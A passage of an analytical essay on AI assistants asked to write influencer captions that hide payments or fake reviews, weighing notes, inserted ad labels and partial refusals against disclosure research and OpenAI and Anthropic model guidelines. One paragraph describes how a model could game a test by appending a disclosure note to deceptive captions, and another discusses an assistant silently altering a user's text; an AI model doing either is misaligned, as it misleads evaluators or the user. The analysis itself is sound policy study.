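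National law also seems to affect how often creators disclose. Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024) studied over a million posts by 400 creators in the United States, Brazil, the Netherlands and Germany in *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*. Disclosure rates differed significantly between some of these countries, and the researchers link the differences directly to legislation. A note about disclosure may therefore be more likely to persuade users who have reason to take the law seriously.

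### What influencers know about the rules

In the ASA's 2024 sample, 82% of the ads that failed had no label of any kind. Someone who posts an ad without a label may not know the rule, may have forgotten it, or may want to hide the payment. The other ads that failed had labels such as "gifted" or "prtrip". Someone who writes "prtrip" is presumably trying to be open but lacks the right words, so a ready-made disclosure would help them.

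Surveys suggest that ignorance of the rules is common but doesn't fully explain nondisclosure. In a UNESCO survey of digital creators, 27% didn't know about their own country's regulations for content creators, according to Net Influencer's *UNESCO study reveals few creators verify information before sharing*. The question was about regulations in general, so some of the other 73% may still not know that they have to disclose a free serum. In a South African follow-up with only 48 participants, also reported by Net Influencer, 59% of creators were unaware of the relevant regulations and 87% wanted training in ethics and freedom of expression.

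In the first survey, only about 7% of creators with brand partnerships said they presented sponsored content without disclosure, while the ASA found that 43% of likely ads lacked adequate disclosure. The figures measure different things in different populations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many creators either don't recognise their own posts as advertising or don't admit to hiding it. A note advising disclosure can help only the creators who don't realise they are advertising.

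Some creators know they should disclose but feel pressure not to. In interviews for the same survey, many told UNESCO (2024) that they struggled to balance transparency with their sponsors' interests. Reminding them of the rule doesn't remove this pressure, but disclosure wording that the brand's lawyers would accept might make the conversation with the brand easier.

The influencer in request 1 has a modest following, which used to be a fairly good sign of inexperience. ARPP's *Observatory of Responsible Influence* reports that in 2022, French creators with fewer than 10,000 followers broke the disclosure rules in 23% of their sponsored posts, compared with 11% for all creators. By 2025 the difference had almost disappeared, according to GALA. A better sign is that she mentioned the gift without being asked. People who want to hide something don't usually bring it up, so ignorance may be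 more common among users like her than among influencers in general.

### Whether training and reminders raise disclosure

The most detailed evidence on training comes from France, where ARPP launched a certificate in responsible influence in 2021. ARPP's *Infographie Observatoire Influence Responsable 2021 2022* (2022) compares creators' posts before and after certification, along with posts by uncertified creators in the same periods.

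| Sponsored posts | Certified, before | Certified, after | Uncertified, early 2021 | Uncertified, early 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear disclosure | 60% | 55% | 47% | 53% |
| Unclear or late disclosure | 18% | 36% | 36% | 34% |
| No disclosure | 22% | 9% | 17% | 13% |

The share of posts with no disclosure fell by 13 percentage points among certified creators and by 4 among the others, so training may have helped. But the share with a clear disclosure fell too. The certified creators had apparently learned that they should disclose, but not always how to do it clearly. This is a good reason for an assistant's note to include the actual disclosure wording.

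In the first half of 2023, less than 1% of certified creators' posts broke the rules, compared with about 7% for other creators. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of training, because the certified creators chose to take the course, had promised to follow the rules, and could lose their certificate if they didn't. They also make up only about 2,200 of France's roughly 150,000 influencers, according to Vie publique. An influencer who gets a note under her caption has made no such promise, and nothing happens to her if she ignores the note.

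British experience is less encouraging. ASA's *Putting influencers on notice after monitoring sweep reveals widespread failure to disclose advertising* reports that the ASA monitored 122 influencers for three weeks in September 2020 and found that they clearly disclosed only 35% of their ads. Disclosure was this low even though the ASA had already contacted them about how to disclose, according to a passage from its report quoted in barnoldlaw's *Influencers* (2021).

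By 2024 the same accounts disclosed 49% of their ads. The ASA changed its method in between and warns against a direct comparison, but it credits part of the improvement to its monitoring and sanctions. The sanctions include naming persistent offenders on its website and buying ads that warn the offenders' likely followers. The accounts still did worse than randomly chosen ones, probably because the ASA had picked them after complaints.

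An assistant's note, unlike a course or a regulator's letter, reaches the influencer while she is preparing a post and is about that post, so she doesn't have to remember a rule she learned earlier. This should help someone who forgot the rule or never knew it, but nobody seems to have published a trial that measures how much.

### Whether people heed a chatbot's cautions

Users see many warnings in chatbot replies, mostly about accuracy or professional advice. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a paper on AI disclaimers, summarises earlier research showing that warnings work only when people notice them, understand them and consider them relevant to their decision. People often overlook standardised warnings about financial products and instead judge by signs such as confidence or authority. When similar warnings appear under many answers, people start to ignore them.

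The generic warning about "applicable laws and platform guidelines" fails on relevance because it would fit under a caption for any product. The specific note is more likely to be read because it mentions the serum and the gift. But a user may still skip it if the assistant adds a disclaimer to every recipe and she has learned to ignore the last paragraph of its replies.

The same paper raises the possibility that a disclaimer makes people trust a system more, because they take it as evidence of honesty. Similarly, if an assistant mentions advertising rules, an influencer could assume it has checked the caption against them and post the caption unchanged.

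This research is about warnings that an answer may be wrong. Advice to disclose requires the user to act, which may make it easier to follow because she only has to paste one line, or harder because she may feel the line spoils her caption.

### When the note reaches nobody

Even a well-written note about disclosure doesn't help if the influencer copies only the caption. Many chat products place a draft in its own box with a copy button, which makes it easy to take the caption without reading anything else. She may also save the caption for next week and forget the advice, or send it to a friend who manages her account and never saw the conversation. The assistant could reduce the problem by mentioning disclosure before the draft, but that would delay the caption she asked for.

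Nobody reads the assistant's remarks in request 5, so advice can't influence an individual post. Advice could still help earlier, if someone at the firm asks an assistant to write the product's instructions or code. That person would read the advice, and one suggestion, such as a required field for the client's name and a label on every post, could affect thousands of posts. The firm could also have the model return its remarks in a separate field and assign someone to read them. If the firm does neither, the advice has no effect.

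### When the user has already decided

The user in request 2 told the assistant to leave out the payment. A note advising her to disclose it contradicts that instruction, and she will probably be irritated and delete it. The note may look good to anyone who later reviews the conversation, because it mentions the rule, but her followers see the same caption they would have seen without it.

If a developer's test of model behaviour counts a reply as acceptable whenever it mentions disclosure, a model can score well by adding a note about disclosure to every deceptive caption it writes. The test would have to examine the caption separately from the note.

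But the advice can sometimes help her. She may know that she is hiding a payment but not that this is generally unlawful or that the brand may also be responsible. The brand may also have told her to hide it, and she may be glad of a reason to refuse. The assistant could give this advice before writing anything and ask whether she still wants the caption. If it writes the caption first, she has little reason to reconsider because she already has what she asked for.

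Advising the employee in request 3 to disclose her job would contradict the post the assistant has just written. A useful note would have to tell her to rewrite the post, so it would be simpler for the assistant to write the honest version.

The café owner's request shows the limit of this approach most clearly, because no disclosure can make invented reviews honest. If the assistant wrote twenty of them and added "Remember that reviews should come from real customers," the owner would have to discard all twenty to follow the advice.

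### Professionals who already comply

A professional who has learned to skip a repeated reminder may also miss new information, such as a different rule for a campaign in another country.

The assistant can avoid much of this. It can give the note once in a conversation and drop it as soon as she says she uses the paid-partnership label. If the assistant has access to earlier conversations, it can take her usual practice into account. It can also shorten the note for someone who writes like a professional, for example to "I've left room for your usual ad label." A professional can read that sentence in a moment, and a beginner who doesn't understand it can ask.

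The trade-off is that a beginner may not ask about the disclosure rules. An assistant that assumes a confident-sounding user knows them will sometimes be wrong, and the audits suggest that many experienced influencers don't disclose properly either.

### The user's choice and the readers' interest

The main argument for advising disclosure is that it treats the user as an adult by informing her and leaving the decision to her. She knows her brand, her followers and her country better than the assistant does. If she ignores the advice, she does so knowingly and bears the legal risk herself. OpenAI's guidance on decisions that a user might regret supports this approach.

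This is a good account of what the assistant owes the user. But her right to decide for herself mainly covers her own risks, such as a fine or an embarrassing question, and here she is also deciding what her followers will know. She can't accept on their behalf the risk that they will buy a serum because of praise they would have discounted had they known it was promotional.

An accountant faces a similar situation when a client mentions some cash income. If the client doesn't seem to know that it is taxable, the accountant explains the rule and can reasonably expect him to follow it. If the client answers, "I know, leave it out," and the accountant does, neither the explanation nor respect for the client's choice excuses the accountant, because he has helped deprive other people of what they were owed.

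Someone could argue that the influencer and the brand owe the followers honesty, and that the assistant has done its part once it has explained the rule. That is plausible in request 1, where the assistant has no reason to think that the influencer will hide the gift. In request 2, the assistant knows that the payment will stay hidden and writes the caption that hides it. Anyone defending this would have to show that helping with a known deception is acceptable as long as the helper first mentions the rule.

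Even in request 1, the assistant can include the disclosure in the caption and still respect the user. If it told her that she could delete the line, she would be just as free to decide, and her followers would no longer depend on her reading the note.

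## Putting a disclosure line into the text

When an assistant puts a disclosure in the text, the influencer copies it along with the rest. For request 1, the assistant could open the caption with "Ad - [brand] sent me this serum for free" and continue with "My mornings have a new favourite step." Her followers learn about the gift unless she deletes the opening. Unlike a note below the caption, the disclosure reaches them even if she copies the caption without reading the rest of the response.

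In the earlier invented example, a note led one in eight of the users who would not otherwise have disclosed to do so. Half of the users in that group didn't know the rule. Suppose 80% of them leave an inserted line in place, as do 20% of those who knew the rule. Half of the whole group would then disclose. These percentages are also invented, but they show why an inserted line can do more than a note.

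Research on defaults gives some support for this. Johnson and Goldstein (*Do Defaults Save Lives?*, 2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82% stayed in. The effect on captions could be smaller, because an influencer has a stronger motive to change the default if she thinks the label makes her caption less attractive.

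Johnson and Goldstein also had a third group, which had no default and had to choose. In that group 79% agreed to donate, almost as many as under the opt-out default. An assistant could copy this design by asking, "Shall I label this as an ad, since the brand gave you the serum?" before it writes anything. She has to answer one more message, but this way she has to decide.

### Wording and position

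A disclosure line protects readers only if they see and understand it. Under the FTC's Guides, a clear and conspicuous disclosure is difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand, and on social media it should be unavoidable. Praise in a video's soundtrack needs a spoken disclosure, and praise in both sound and picture needs a disclosure in both. If the influencer mentions filming a video, the assistant should therefore tell her that a line in the caption is not enough if she praises the serum aloud.

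The agency's *Disclosures 101 for Social Media Influencers* (2019) gives practical advice on meeting this standard. It warns that people will probably miss a disclosure on a profile page, at the end of a post or behind a "more" link, and tells influencers not to mix the disclosure into a group of hashtags. It accepts "ad", "sponsored" and a plain sentence thanking the brand for the free product, but considers "sp", "spon" and "collab" too vague.

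British guidance is stricter about some of these words. The ASA recommends putting "Ad" first and discourages influencers from using "sponsored", "in association with" or a thank-you to the brand. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive criticises disclosures at the end of a long list of tags, and posts that tag a company without explaining the relationship. French law provides the wording "Publicité" or "Collaboration commerciale".

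An assistant often doesn't know which country the user or her followers live in. For an English caption, "Ad" at the start is the safest choice because American and British guidance both accept it. The assistant can then add a few words about what she received.

Here is a caption with a weak disclosure:

> My mornings have a new favourite step. Light, smells of oranges, and I keep skipping foundation. Thank you @[brand]! #skincare #glow #vitaminc #collab #morningroutine

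The thank-you could come from any happy customer. "#collab" is vague, and it sits between two ordinary hashtags at the end, where Instagram may hide it behind "more". A better version would be:

> Ad - @[brand] sent me this serum for free. My mornings have a new favourite step. Light, smells of oranges, and I keep skipping foundation. #skincare #glow #vitaminc #morningroutine

Followers now learn about the gift before they read the praise, and they can see from "for free" what the brand provided. The assistant has also removed "#collab", which added nothing. If the brand had paid her, the opening should have been "Ad - @[brand] paid me to post about this serum", because "sent me this serum for free" would have left out the fee.

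The same approach works for the employee in request 3 once the assistant removes the claim that she is a customer. She could begin, "I work for the company that makes this software." Listing her job title on her forum profile would not be enough, since most readers will never open the profile.

In request 5, every post needs its own disclosure. A follower may see only the fourth post in a series, so a label on the first one doesn't help her.

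### Advertising disclosures and AI labels

An advertising disclosure identifies who has a stake in the message, while an AI label describes how it was produced. If an influencer writes her own caption about a serum she received for free, the caption needs an advertising disclosure, and an AI label would be false. If she buys the serum herself and has an assistant write the caption, she has no material connection to disclose, though she may choose to mention the AI.

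Article 50 of the EU's AI Act deals with the second kind of label. It requires developers of generative systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to mark the systems' output, including text, in a form that software can detect. The Act, adopted in 2024, set the article to apply from 2 August 2026. The mark may help a platform identify AI text, but a follower reading the caption would not see it.

The article also requires those who use such systems professionally to disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images, audio or video. They must disclose AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and even then they are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

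The influencer's caption is very unlikely to need a visible AI label under these rules, because it recommends a serum, which is hardly a matter of public interest, and she reads it before posting. The marketing firm in request 5 can't rely on human review, but most of its posts are also ordinary promotion. A post with health claims about a supplement would be a harder case.

Another part of Article 50 could affect the firm if its product also replies to followers' comments. It requires that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, by being told unless it is obvious. A follower who asks, "Did this really help your skin?" would then learn that software is answering her, but not that a brand is paying for the answer.

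Both duties involve adding a label to text, so an assistant could easily confuse them and end the serum caption with only "Written with AI". That label might be worse than none if followers take it as a sign that the influencer is open about everything.

### Whether readers notice the label

*Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016) tested disclosure labels on native advertising, which is advertising designed to look like the articles around it. In the first of two experiments, 242 adults read a sponsored article on a news site. The researchers varied the label's wording and its position (above, within or below the article). Fewer than 8% of participants recognised the article as advertising. Participants whose label included "advertising" or "sponsored" recognised it more often than those whose label used vaguer wording.

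The label's position also mattered. In the second experiment, the researchers tracked participants' eyes and found that about 90% looked at a label in the middle of the article, about 60% at one below it, and only about 40% at one above it. People seem to have skipped the top of the page and gone straight to the story.

The top label in the experiment stood outside the article, much like the banner advertisements that people have learned to ignore. "Ad - @[brand] sent me this serum for free" is the first sentence of the caption, so a follower who reads the caption at all will probably start there. Although the finding seems to conflict with the regulators' advice to put the disclosure first, it is a better argument against relying only on a platform's small label above the picture.

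The worked example shows how much the label's position could matter. In it, unlabelled praise raised the reader's estimate to about 75%, while praise she knew was paid for left it at 50%. If everyone who notices a label understands it, the average estimate would be about 65% when 40% of readers notice the label and about 52% when 90% do.

The wording of a disclosure has similar effects on Instagram. In *Disclosing Instagram Influencer Advertising* (2017), Evans, Phua and colleagues showed 237 students an influencer's post with "Paid Ad", "Sponsored", "SP" or no disclosure. "Paid Ad" made students more likely to recognise the post as advertising. Those who recognised it and remembered the disclosure thought less of the brand and were less willing to share the post.

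*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers. Disclosure made people more likely to recognise advertising, activated their persuasion knowledge and increased their resistance to the message. It also lowered their opinion of the brand and of the source's credibility.

The influencer doesn't want her followers to think less of the brand, which is why some users will delete the line. The followers' lower opinion may be a sign that the line works, but the experiments mostly measured recognition and attitudes, not whether people made better purchases. A label could also make some readers distrust a good serum too much.

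### Whether disclosure makes speakers less careful

The person who discloses may also change her behaviour. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with students who estimated the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and advisers who could examine it more closely suggested a value to them.

The researchers paid some advisers for accurate estimates and others for high ones. Some of the estimators whose advisers gained from high estimates were told about this incentive, and others were not.

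| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Advisers exaggerated more when their incentive was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to make up for this, so their average estimate went up. The researchers suggest that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, while others felt the warning had given them permission to be biased.

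If influencers react in the same way, adding a disclosure line could lead to more extravagant captions. The influencer might write "Ad" at the top and then feel free to call the serum life-changing. Whether this happens depends on both her and the assistant, which writes the praise. The assistant isn't paid for the promotion, and it can keep the praise at the same level with or without the label.

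The students' situation also differs from hers because they could not refuse the incentive, while an influencer can turn down a gift. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they had to disclose it. Influencers also have returning followers, whom they may lose if they exaggerate in every labelled post. The coin experiment is therefore a reason to check how the praise is worded, but only a weak reason to leave out the label.

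### Telling the user about the line

An assistant can add the disclosure line openly or without comment. To do it openly, it might write below the caption, "I've opened with an ad label because the brand gave you the serum. You can change it if I've misunderstood the arrangement." If it doesn't mention the line, the influencer finds out when she reads the caption or when a follower mentions it.

If the assistant adds a disclosure line without telling her, she will probably see it in request 1, where it opens a three-sentence caption. But she could easily miss one in the fourth paragraph of a long blog post, and some changes are harder to spot than an extra line. Quietly replacing "I found this serum" with "I was sent this serum" makes the caption more honest, but it also changes what she appears to say. If the brand has already approved the wording, an unnoticed change could also get her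 into trouble with them.

Several rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) support telling her. In one example, an operator has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The assistant should give the distance in kilometres and mention that it can't answer in miles. OpenAI counts omitting that remark as a violation because it misleads the user about the conflict between the two instructions.

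The influencer's case is slightly different because no operator has ordered the assistant to add a disclosure. The more relevant rule is that the assistant must not covertly pursue goals that materially affect its content unless someone with authority has instructed it to. Adding a disclosure line for the followers' sake without telling the user seems to break this rule. OpenAI also requires a model to identify any information it adds to a response because of local law.

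Adding a disclosure line doesn't force the influencer to do anything, because she can delete it. If the assistant insisted on the line after she had explained that she would use another label, it would come close to "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", which OpenAI forbids its models to adopt as a goal of their own.

A disclosure line can also be part of doing the job well. Under the same guidelines, the assistant should consider what users and third parties would plausibly want when it interprets a request, and should prefer a finished text to one that needs more work. An influencer who asks for a caption presumably wants one she can post without breaking the law, and her followers would presumably want to know about the gift. If she has given no instruction either way, the assistant can reasonably include the line, as long as it tells her.

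Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) supports a similar conclusion on grounds of honesty. It objects to a model delivering a watered-down answer while pretending that it is the full one. This applies most clearly if the assistant weakens the praise in the caption because it disapproves of hidden advertising, and lets the influencer think it did its best. Adding a disclosure line without telling her may not make the caption worse, but it still gives her something other than what she asked for. Anthropic generally ranks ethical conduct, which includes honesty, above helpfulness, so honesty towards followers doesn't justify being less than honest with the user.

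### Captions the user has already written

Adding a disclosure line works best when the assistant writes the caption itself. For a task like translating the influencer's own caption into Spanish, OpenAI tells models to change only what the user asked them to change.

The Model Spec gives an example in which a user asks the assistant to add type labels to a short piece of code. The code is supposed to find the smallest number in a list, but a bug can make it wrongly return zero. In a chat, the assistant should add the labels, leave the bug in place and point it out below the code. Similarly, if a user asks for a Spanish translation of a caption that lacks a disclosure, the assistant should translate the caption as written and mention the missing disclosure separately, with a Spanish disclosure line ready to paste.

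If an assistant is changing code and a program will use the output, it should return only the modified code, leaving any bug in place and unmentioned. Under the same rule, a model that a marketing firm uses only to translate posts could leave a missing disclosure unmentioned. The firm would have to check the original posts before sending them, or ask the model to look for missing disclosures.

### Insertion in automated products

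In request 5, adding a disclosure line to the post works much better than recommending one, because the line reaches the public even though nobody reads the assistant's remarks.

The assistant may not know enough to write the correct disclosure line. A post on a serum brand's own account usually doesn't need "Paid partnership", because followers can see that the brand is promoting itself. The same post does need a disclosure if it runs on the account of a skincare fan who appears independent. The assistant can tell these cases apart only if the firm's instructions identify the account and the client.

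The requested format can also rule out a disclosure. When a program calls a model, OpenAI wants the model to return exactly the requested output, in the requested format. A disclosure at the start of a post would usually fit an instruction to return only the text, because it is part of the post, but it would not fit an instruction to return a five-word slogan. The firm requesting the post can avoid this problem by using a separate field for the disclosure, which its software places at the top of every post.

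The assistant can't notify anyone at the time, but the firm's developers could still learn about the disclosure line from the model's documentation or by testing the product. If they find it only after the posts have gone out, they may replace the model with one that doesn't add disclosures, and followers would be no better off.

### When the user deletes the line

Insertion fails most simply when the influencer deletes the line, which she can do in a second without the assistant ever detecting it.

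She may have a good reason to delete the disclosure line. She may plan to disclose the gift in a spoken introduction to her video, though the FTC would still want a written disclosure if the caption itself praises the serum. Or she may be replacing "Ad" with a phrase her national regulator prefers.

If a user deletes the disclosure line to hide that the serum was a gift, she is more clearly responsible than if the assistant had written the caption without one, provided the assistant explained why the line was there. But this doesn't help a follower who has already bought the serum.

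### When the assistant guesses wrongly

An assistant may also disclose a connection that doesn't exist. For example, a user might write, "The brand sent me its new serum," when she means that she ordered it from the brand's website. If the assistant added "Ad - @[brand] sent me this serum for free," the disclosure would be false, and readers would discount an honest customer's opinion. In the worked example, that would leave them at 50% instead of 80%.

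A false disclosure can also benefit the person who posts it. Taylor Lorenz reported in *The Atlantic* in 2018 that some aspiring influencers posted fake sponsored content to look as if brands wanted to work with them. A brand could reasonably object to someone who claims a partnership it never agreed to.

How much the assistant should guess depends on what the user has told it. If she mentions a gift, the assistant can disclose a gift but shouldn't call it a paid partnership. If her message could mean either a purchase or a gift, the assistant can write the caption for the more likely case and state its assumption below. OpenAI recommends this approach for a question about colleges in Rochester, where the assistant answers for the city in New York and asks the user to say if she meant another one.

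If the assistant guesses a disclosure wrong and the user copies it, she publishes a false statement under her own name. When the assistant can't tell whether she was paid or given the product, leaving a gap such as "[Ad - gifted or paid?]" may be better than guessing. The gap looks unfinished, so she is unlikely to post it by accident, and she can fill it in faster than she could answer several questions. In an automated product, the gap could end up in a published post, so the operator has to supply the information beforehand.

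### When the platform already shows a label

The influencer may also turn on Instagram's paid-partnership label, which would give her post two disclosures because the caption already begins with "Ad". This looks clumsy but does little harm. The FTC advises influencers not to assume that a platform's disclosure tool is good enough, and to consider using it along with their own disclosure. The eye-tracking results support this advice, since readers miss a label outside the text more easily than one inside it.

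If a user says she always uses the platform's label, the assistant should leave the disclosure line out of the text. It can mention once that regulators may expect more than the label.

### When the user has asked for the opposite

In request 2, adding "Ad - @[brand] paid me to post this" contradicts the user's instruction to hide the payment. If the assistant adds the line without telling her, it is deceiving her, and she will delete the line as soon as she notices it. She may also wonder what else the assistant has changed.

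If the assistant adds a disclosure line and tells the user about it, it is declining part of her request and should say so clearly. It could write, "I've included the ad label because I won't write a version that hides the payment." Writing "I've added a small label for you!" would present the refusal as a favour.

The October 2025 Model Spec gives an assistant little support for overriding the user, because explicit instructions take precedence over its default against misleading third parties. OpenAI also wants models to comply with operators' requests "without trying to police the truth". Anthropic asks Claude to avoid deceptive actions while helping people, and to benefit society as well as the user. That gives Claude more room to decline the request, but not to change the user's caption without telling them.

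### When the line makes false claims more believable

Disclosing the gift doesn't correct invented praise, such as the smell of oranges in the sample caption. The FTC tells influencers they can't describe their experience with a product they haven't tried, or invent claims that the advertiser would need scientific proof to make.

A label might even make such a claim more believable, because some readers may think that someone who admits to a gift is also honest about the product. Hwang and Jeong (2016) found something similar in *"This is a sponsored blog post, but all opinions are my own"*. A simple disclosure of sponsorship made a blogger less credible, but adding that the opinions were honest removed most of this effect. A dishonest blogger could have added the same phrase just as easily.

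An assistant should not add "all opinions my own" to make the ad label less off-putting, unless the user has said that the brand had no control over what they wrote.

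## Refusing all or part of the request

An assistant that won't help hide a payment can give a flat refusal of one sentence, or it can refuse and explain why. In a partial refusal, it also gives the user an honest version to post.

### How to word a refusal

The user in request 2 wants a caption that doesn't look like an ad and leaves out the payment. A flat refusal would be:

> Sorry, I can't help with that.

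She can't tell from this whether the assistant objects to the hidden payment, to claims about skincare or to writing in her voice. She may change a few words, get her caption, and never learn what was wrong with the first request. A refusal with reasons tells her:

> I can't write a caption that hides the payment, because your followers would take it for an unpaid opinion. Hiding the payment can also break advertising law.

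Now she knows what the problem is, but she still has nothing to post. A partial refusal gives her a draft:

> I can't leave out the payment, but I can keep the rest from sounding like a commercial:
>
> Ad - @[brand] paid me to post about this serum. I've used it every morning for [how long], and [what you noticed]. The one thing I'd change is [anything you didn't like].

"Don't make it look like an ad" is partly about style. The assistant can follow that part by avoiding slogans and leaving room for a criticism, while keeping the label so followers know the post is an ad.

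The café owner in request 4 could get the same flat refusal. With reasons, it might be:

> I can't write reviews from made-up customers. They would mislead people deciding whether to visit your café, and posting them is illegal in many countries.

A partial refusal is harder here because no honest version of an invented review exists. What remains is the owner's wish for more reviews, and the assistant can help with that:

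> I can't write reviews by invented customers, but I can help you get real ones. You could put this card on the tables:
>
> "How was it today? Good or bad, other people would like to know. Leave a review at [link]."

The owner may find this a poor substitute, because he wanted 20 five-star reviews this afternoon and the card will bring in only a few reviews over the coming weeks, some of them negative.

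In request 5, the marketing firm's software may publish whatever the model returns, so "Sorry, I can't help with that" could appear on a client's account. If the model refuses only part of the request, its explanation could be published above the advertisement. The firm can prevent this by giving the model a separate field for refusals and having the software hold back any post when the model fills in that field.

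### The roommate advertisement

The October 2025 Model Spec has a good example of a partial refusal. A user asks for a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn, "someone fun and active", and adds "No white people". OpenAI wants the assistant to say it can help with the ad but can't include a racial exclusion, because that would be discriminatory, and then to write the full ad without the exclusion.

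The user learns what the assistant left out and why, and he has an ad he can post immediately. If the assistant had dropped the exclusion without comment, he might have thought it had overlooked his instruction. OpenAI tells models to say so when they can't follow an instruction, and then to try to follow the rest.

In a companion example, the same user writes "No parents" instead. The assistant should write the ad exactly as he asked, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. Disliking a condition is therefore not enough reason to leave it out. The racial exclusion, by contrast, falls under a root rule that no user can override, which protects groups defined by characteristics such as race and religion.

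Like the influencer's followers, the people whom the racial exclusion would shut out take no part in the conversation. OpenAI protects them anyway, so its chain of command can put third parties ahead of an explicit instruction when a root rule covers them. The default against misleading third parties isn't a root rule. The roommate ad shows how an assistant can refuse to hide a payment, but the assistant needs another rule to justify the refusal.

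### When the user states an illicit purpose

One possible basis for refusing is OpenAI's root rule against facilitating illicit behaviour. Under this rule, models should refuse when a user indicates illicit intent, even if they would give the same information in another context, because helping would implicitly endorse the behaviour.

In one example, a user wants help building a spherical bomb and asks for its volume so that he can buy enough explosives. The assistant should refuse, although the formula is in school textbooks. Another user asks only for the volume of a spherical bomb, and the assistant should calculate it. OpenAI also rejects a reply to the first user in which the assistant declines to help and then does the calculation anyway. The equivalent in request 2 would be "I can't help you hide a payment, but here is a caption that doesn't mention it."

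The café owner states his purpose when he asks for invented customers, and publishing their reviews would be illegal in the United States and Britain. His request is illicit on most readings of the word. The influencer in request 2 also states her purpose, but a hidden fee is much less serious than a bomb, and she may not know that hiding it is generally unlawful. OpenAI's rule allows the assistant to explain neutrally to such a user that something is illicit and what the consequences could be, or to suggest an alternative, as long as it doesn't shame her for asking.

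It is less clear whether such users should get an alternative. OpenAI generally wants models to offer what help they can when they refuse, but says users who explicitly state illicit intent should get a simple refusal. Yet in another example, someone asks how to replicate a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. OpenAI recommends declining and offering help with appealing the insurer's decision or finding a patient advocate, and it counts a bare refusal as a violation.

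The two instructions are consistent if the exception is for people whose goal is itself illicit. The patient's goal of getting an insurer to pay a claim is legitimate, but the assistant can't help with any part of the bomb builder's goal. The café owner and the influencer are more like the patient, because the assistant can honestly help him attract customers and help her fulfil her contract with a brand.

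### When the connection is unclear

Most users don't say why they want something. A request for a five-star review of headphones may come from a happy buyer or from someone the seller has promised a refund. OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions in such cases and comply, unless another rule forbids it. It also tells them never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In the bomb example, asking the second user whether he really plans to build one would break this rule.

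Under the rule, the assistant can still ask for facts it needs. Suppose a user who wants a caption writes, "The brand sent me its new serum." The assistant can ask whether the serum was a gift, because it will write the caption either way and the answer only affects the wording of the disclosure. It would be screening the user if it asked, "Are you going to hide this from your followers?" and planned to refuse if the answer was yes.

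The café owner might also have asked for "twenty reviews for my café" without mentioning invented customers. He could have comment cards to type up, or need sample text for a website that isn't public yet. The assistant can ask him for the customers' comments, since it can't write anything true about their meals without them. If he replies that there are none and asks the assistant to make some up for the review site, he has made clear that he wants to post fake reviews.

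Marketers often use words that could sound suspicious. A brand manager who wants a post to sound "less like an ad" may only want fewer exclamation marks, and the post may be for the brand's own account. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user wants content that makes a competitor look bad. The assistant should offer to write about the strengths of the user's product and ask where it does better. Refusing to spread "negative or false information" is a violation, because the user never asked for anything false.

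### Safe completions

OpenAI used to prefer shorter refusals. Its *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first edition in May 2024, gave only "I can't help with that" as the ideal reply to a request for tips on getting away with shoplifting. Since GPT-5, the company has wanted its models to give a brief reason in most cases and then as much safe help as they can, which it calls a safe completion.

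Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how OpenAI trains models to do this. In the first stage, a model learns from sample answers to choose between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and refusing while offering an alternative. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and gets a reward for each one. Two scores between 0 and 1 determine the reward:

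reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer that seriously violates OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 0, so it gets no credit however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but gets little credit because it doesn't help the user. An answer can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by clearly explaining the refusal and offering a good alternative that serves the user's underlying goal.

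Invented scores for request 2 show how this could work. The result depends on how seriously the policy treats a hidden payment.

| Response to request 2 | Helpfulness | Reward if hiding the payment is a serious violation | Reward if it is a minor violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption that hides the payment | 1.0 | 1.0 × 0 = 0 | 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
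| Honest caption with a brief reason | 0.7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |

Training favours the honest caption if hiding the payment counts as serious, but favours the deceptive one if it counts as minor, because the extra helpfulness then outweighs the small loss of safety. Yuan and colleagues' published results cover illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive data, with no separate figures for disguised promotion, so they don't show which rating is closer to OpenAI's practice.

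Yuan and colleagues compared this method with training that only teaches a model when to refuse. They trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety training. They also compared o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each, and another model graded the answers.

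GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on prompts with an unclear purpose and 10 points safer on malicious ones. In the comparison of the two smaller models, the new training improved safety on unclear prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones. It also raised helpfulness on malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which by definition gives a hard refusal the lowest score.

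The researchers therefore also had three to five human reviewers compare each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers did not know which model had written which answer or what OpenAI's policy was.

| Human reviewers' judgement | Smaller model, refusal training | Smaller model, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
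| Share of comparisons in which this answer was the more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is weaker evidence about the training method, because GPT-5 Thinking is also a more capable model. The smaller pair is a fairer test, and the reviewers found its safe completions much more helpful and about as safe.

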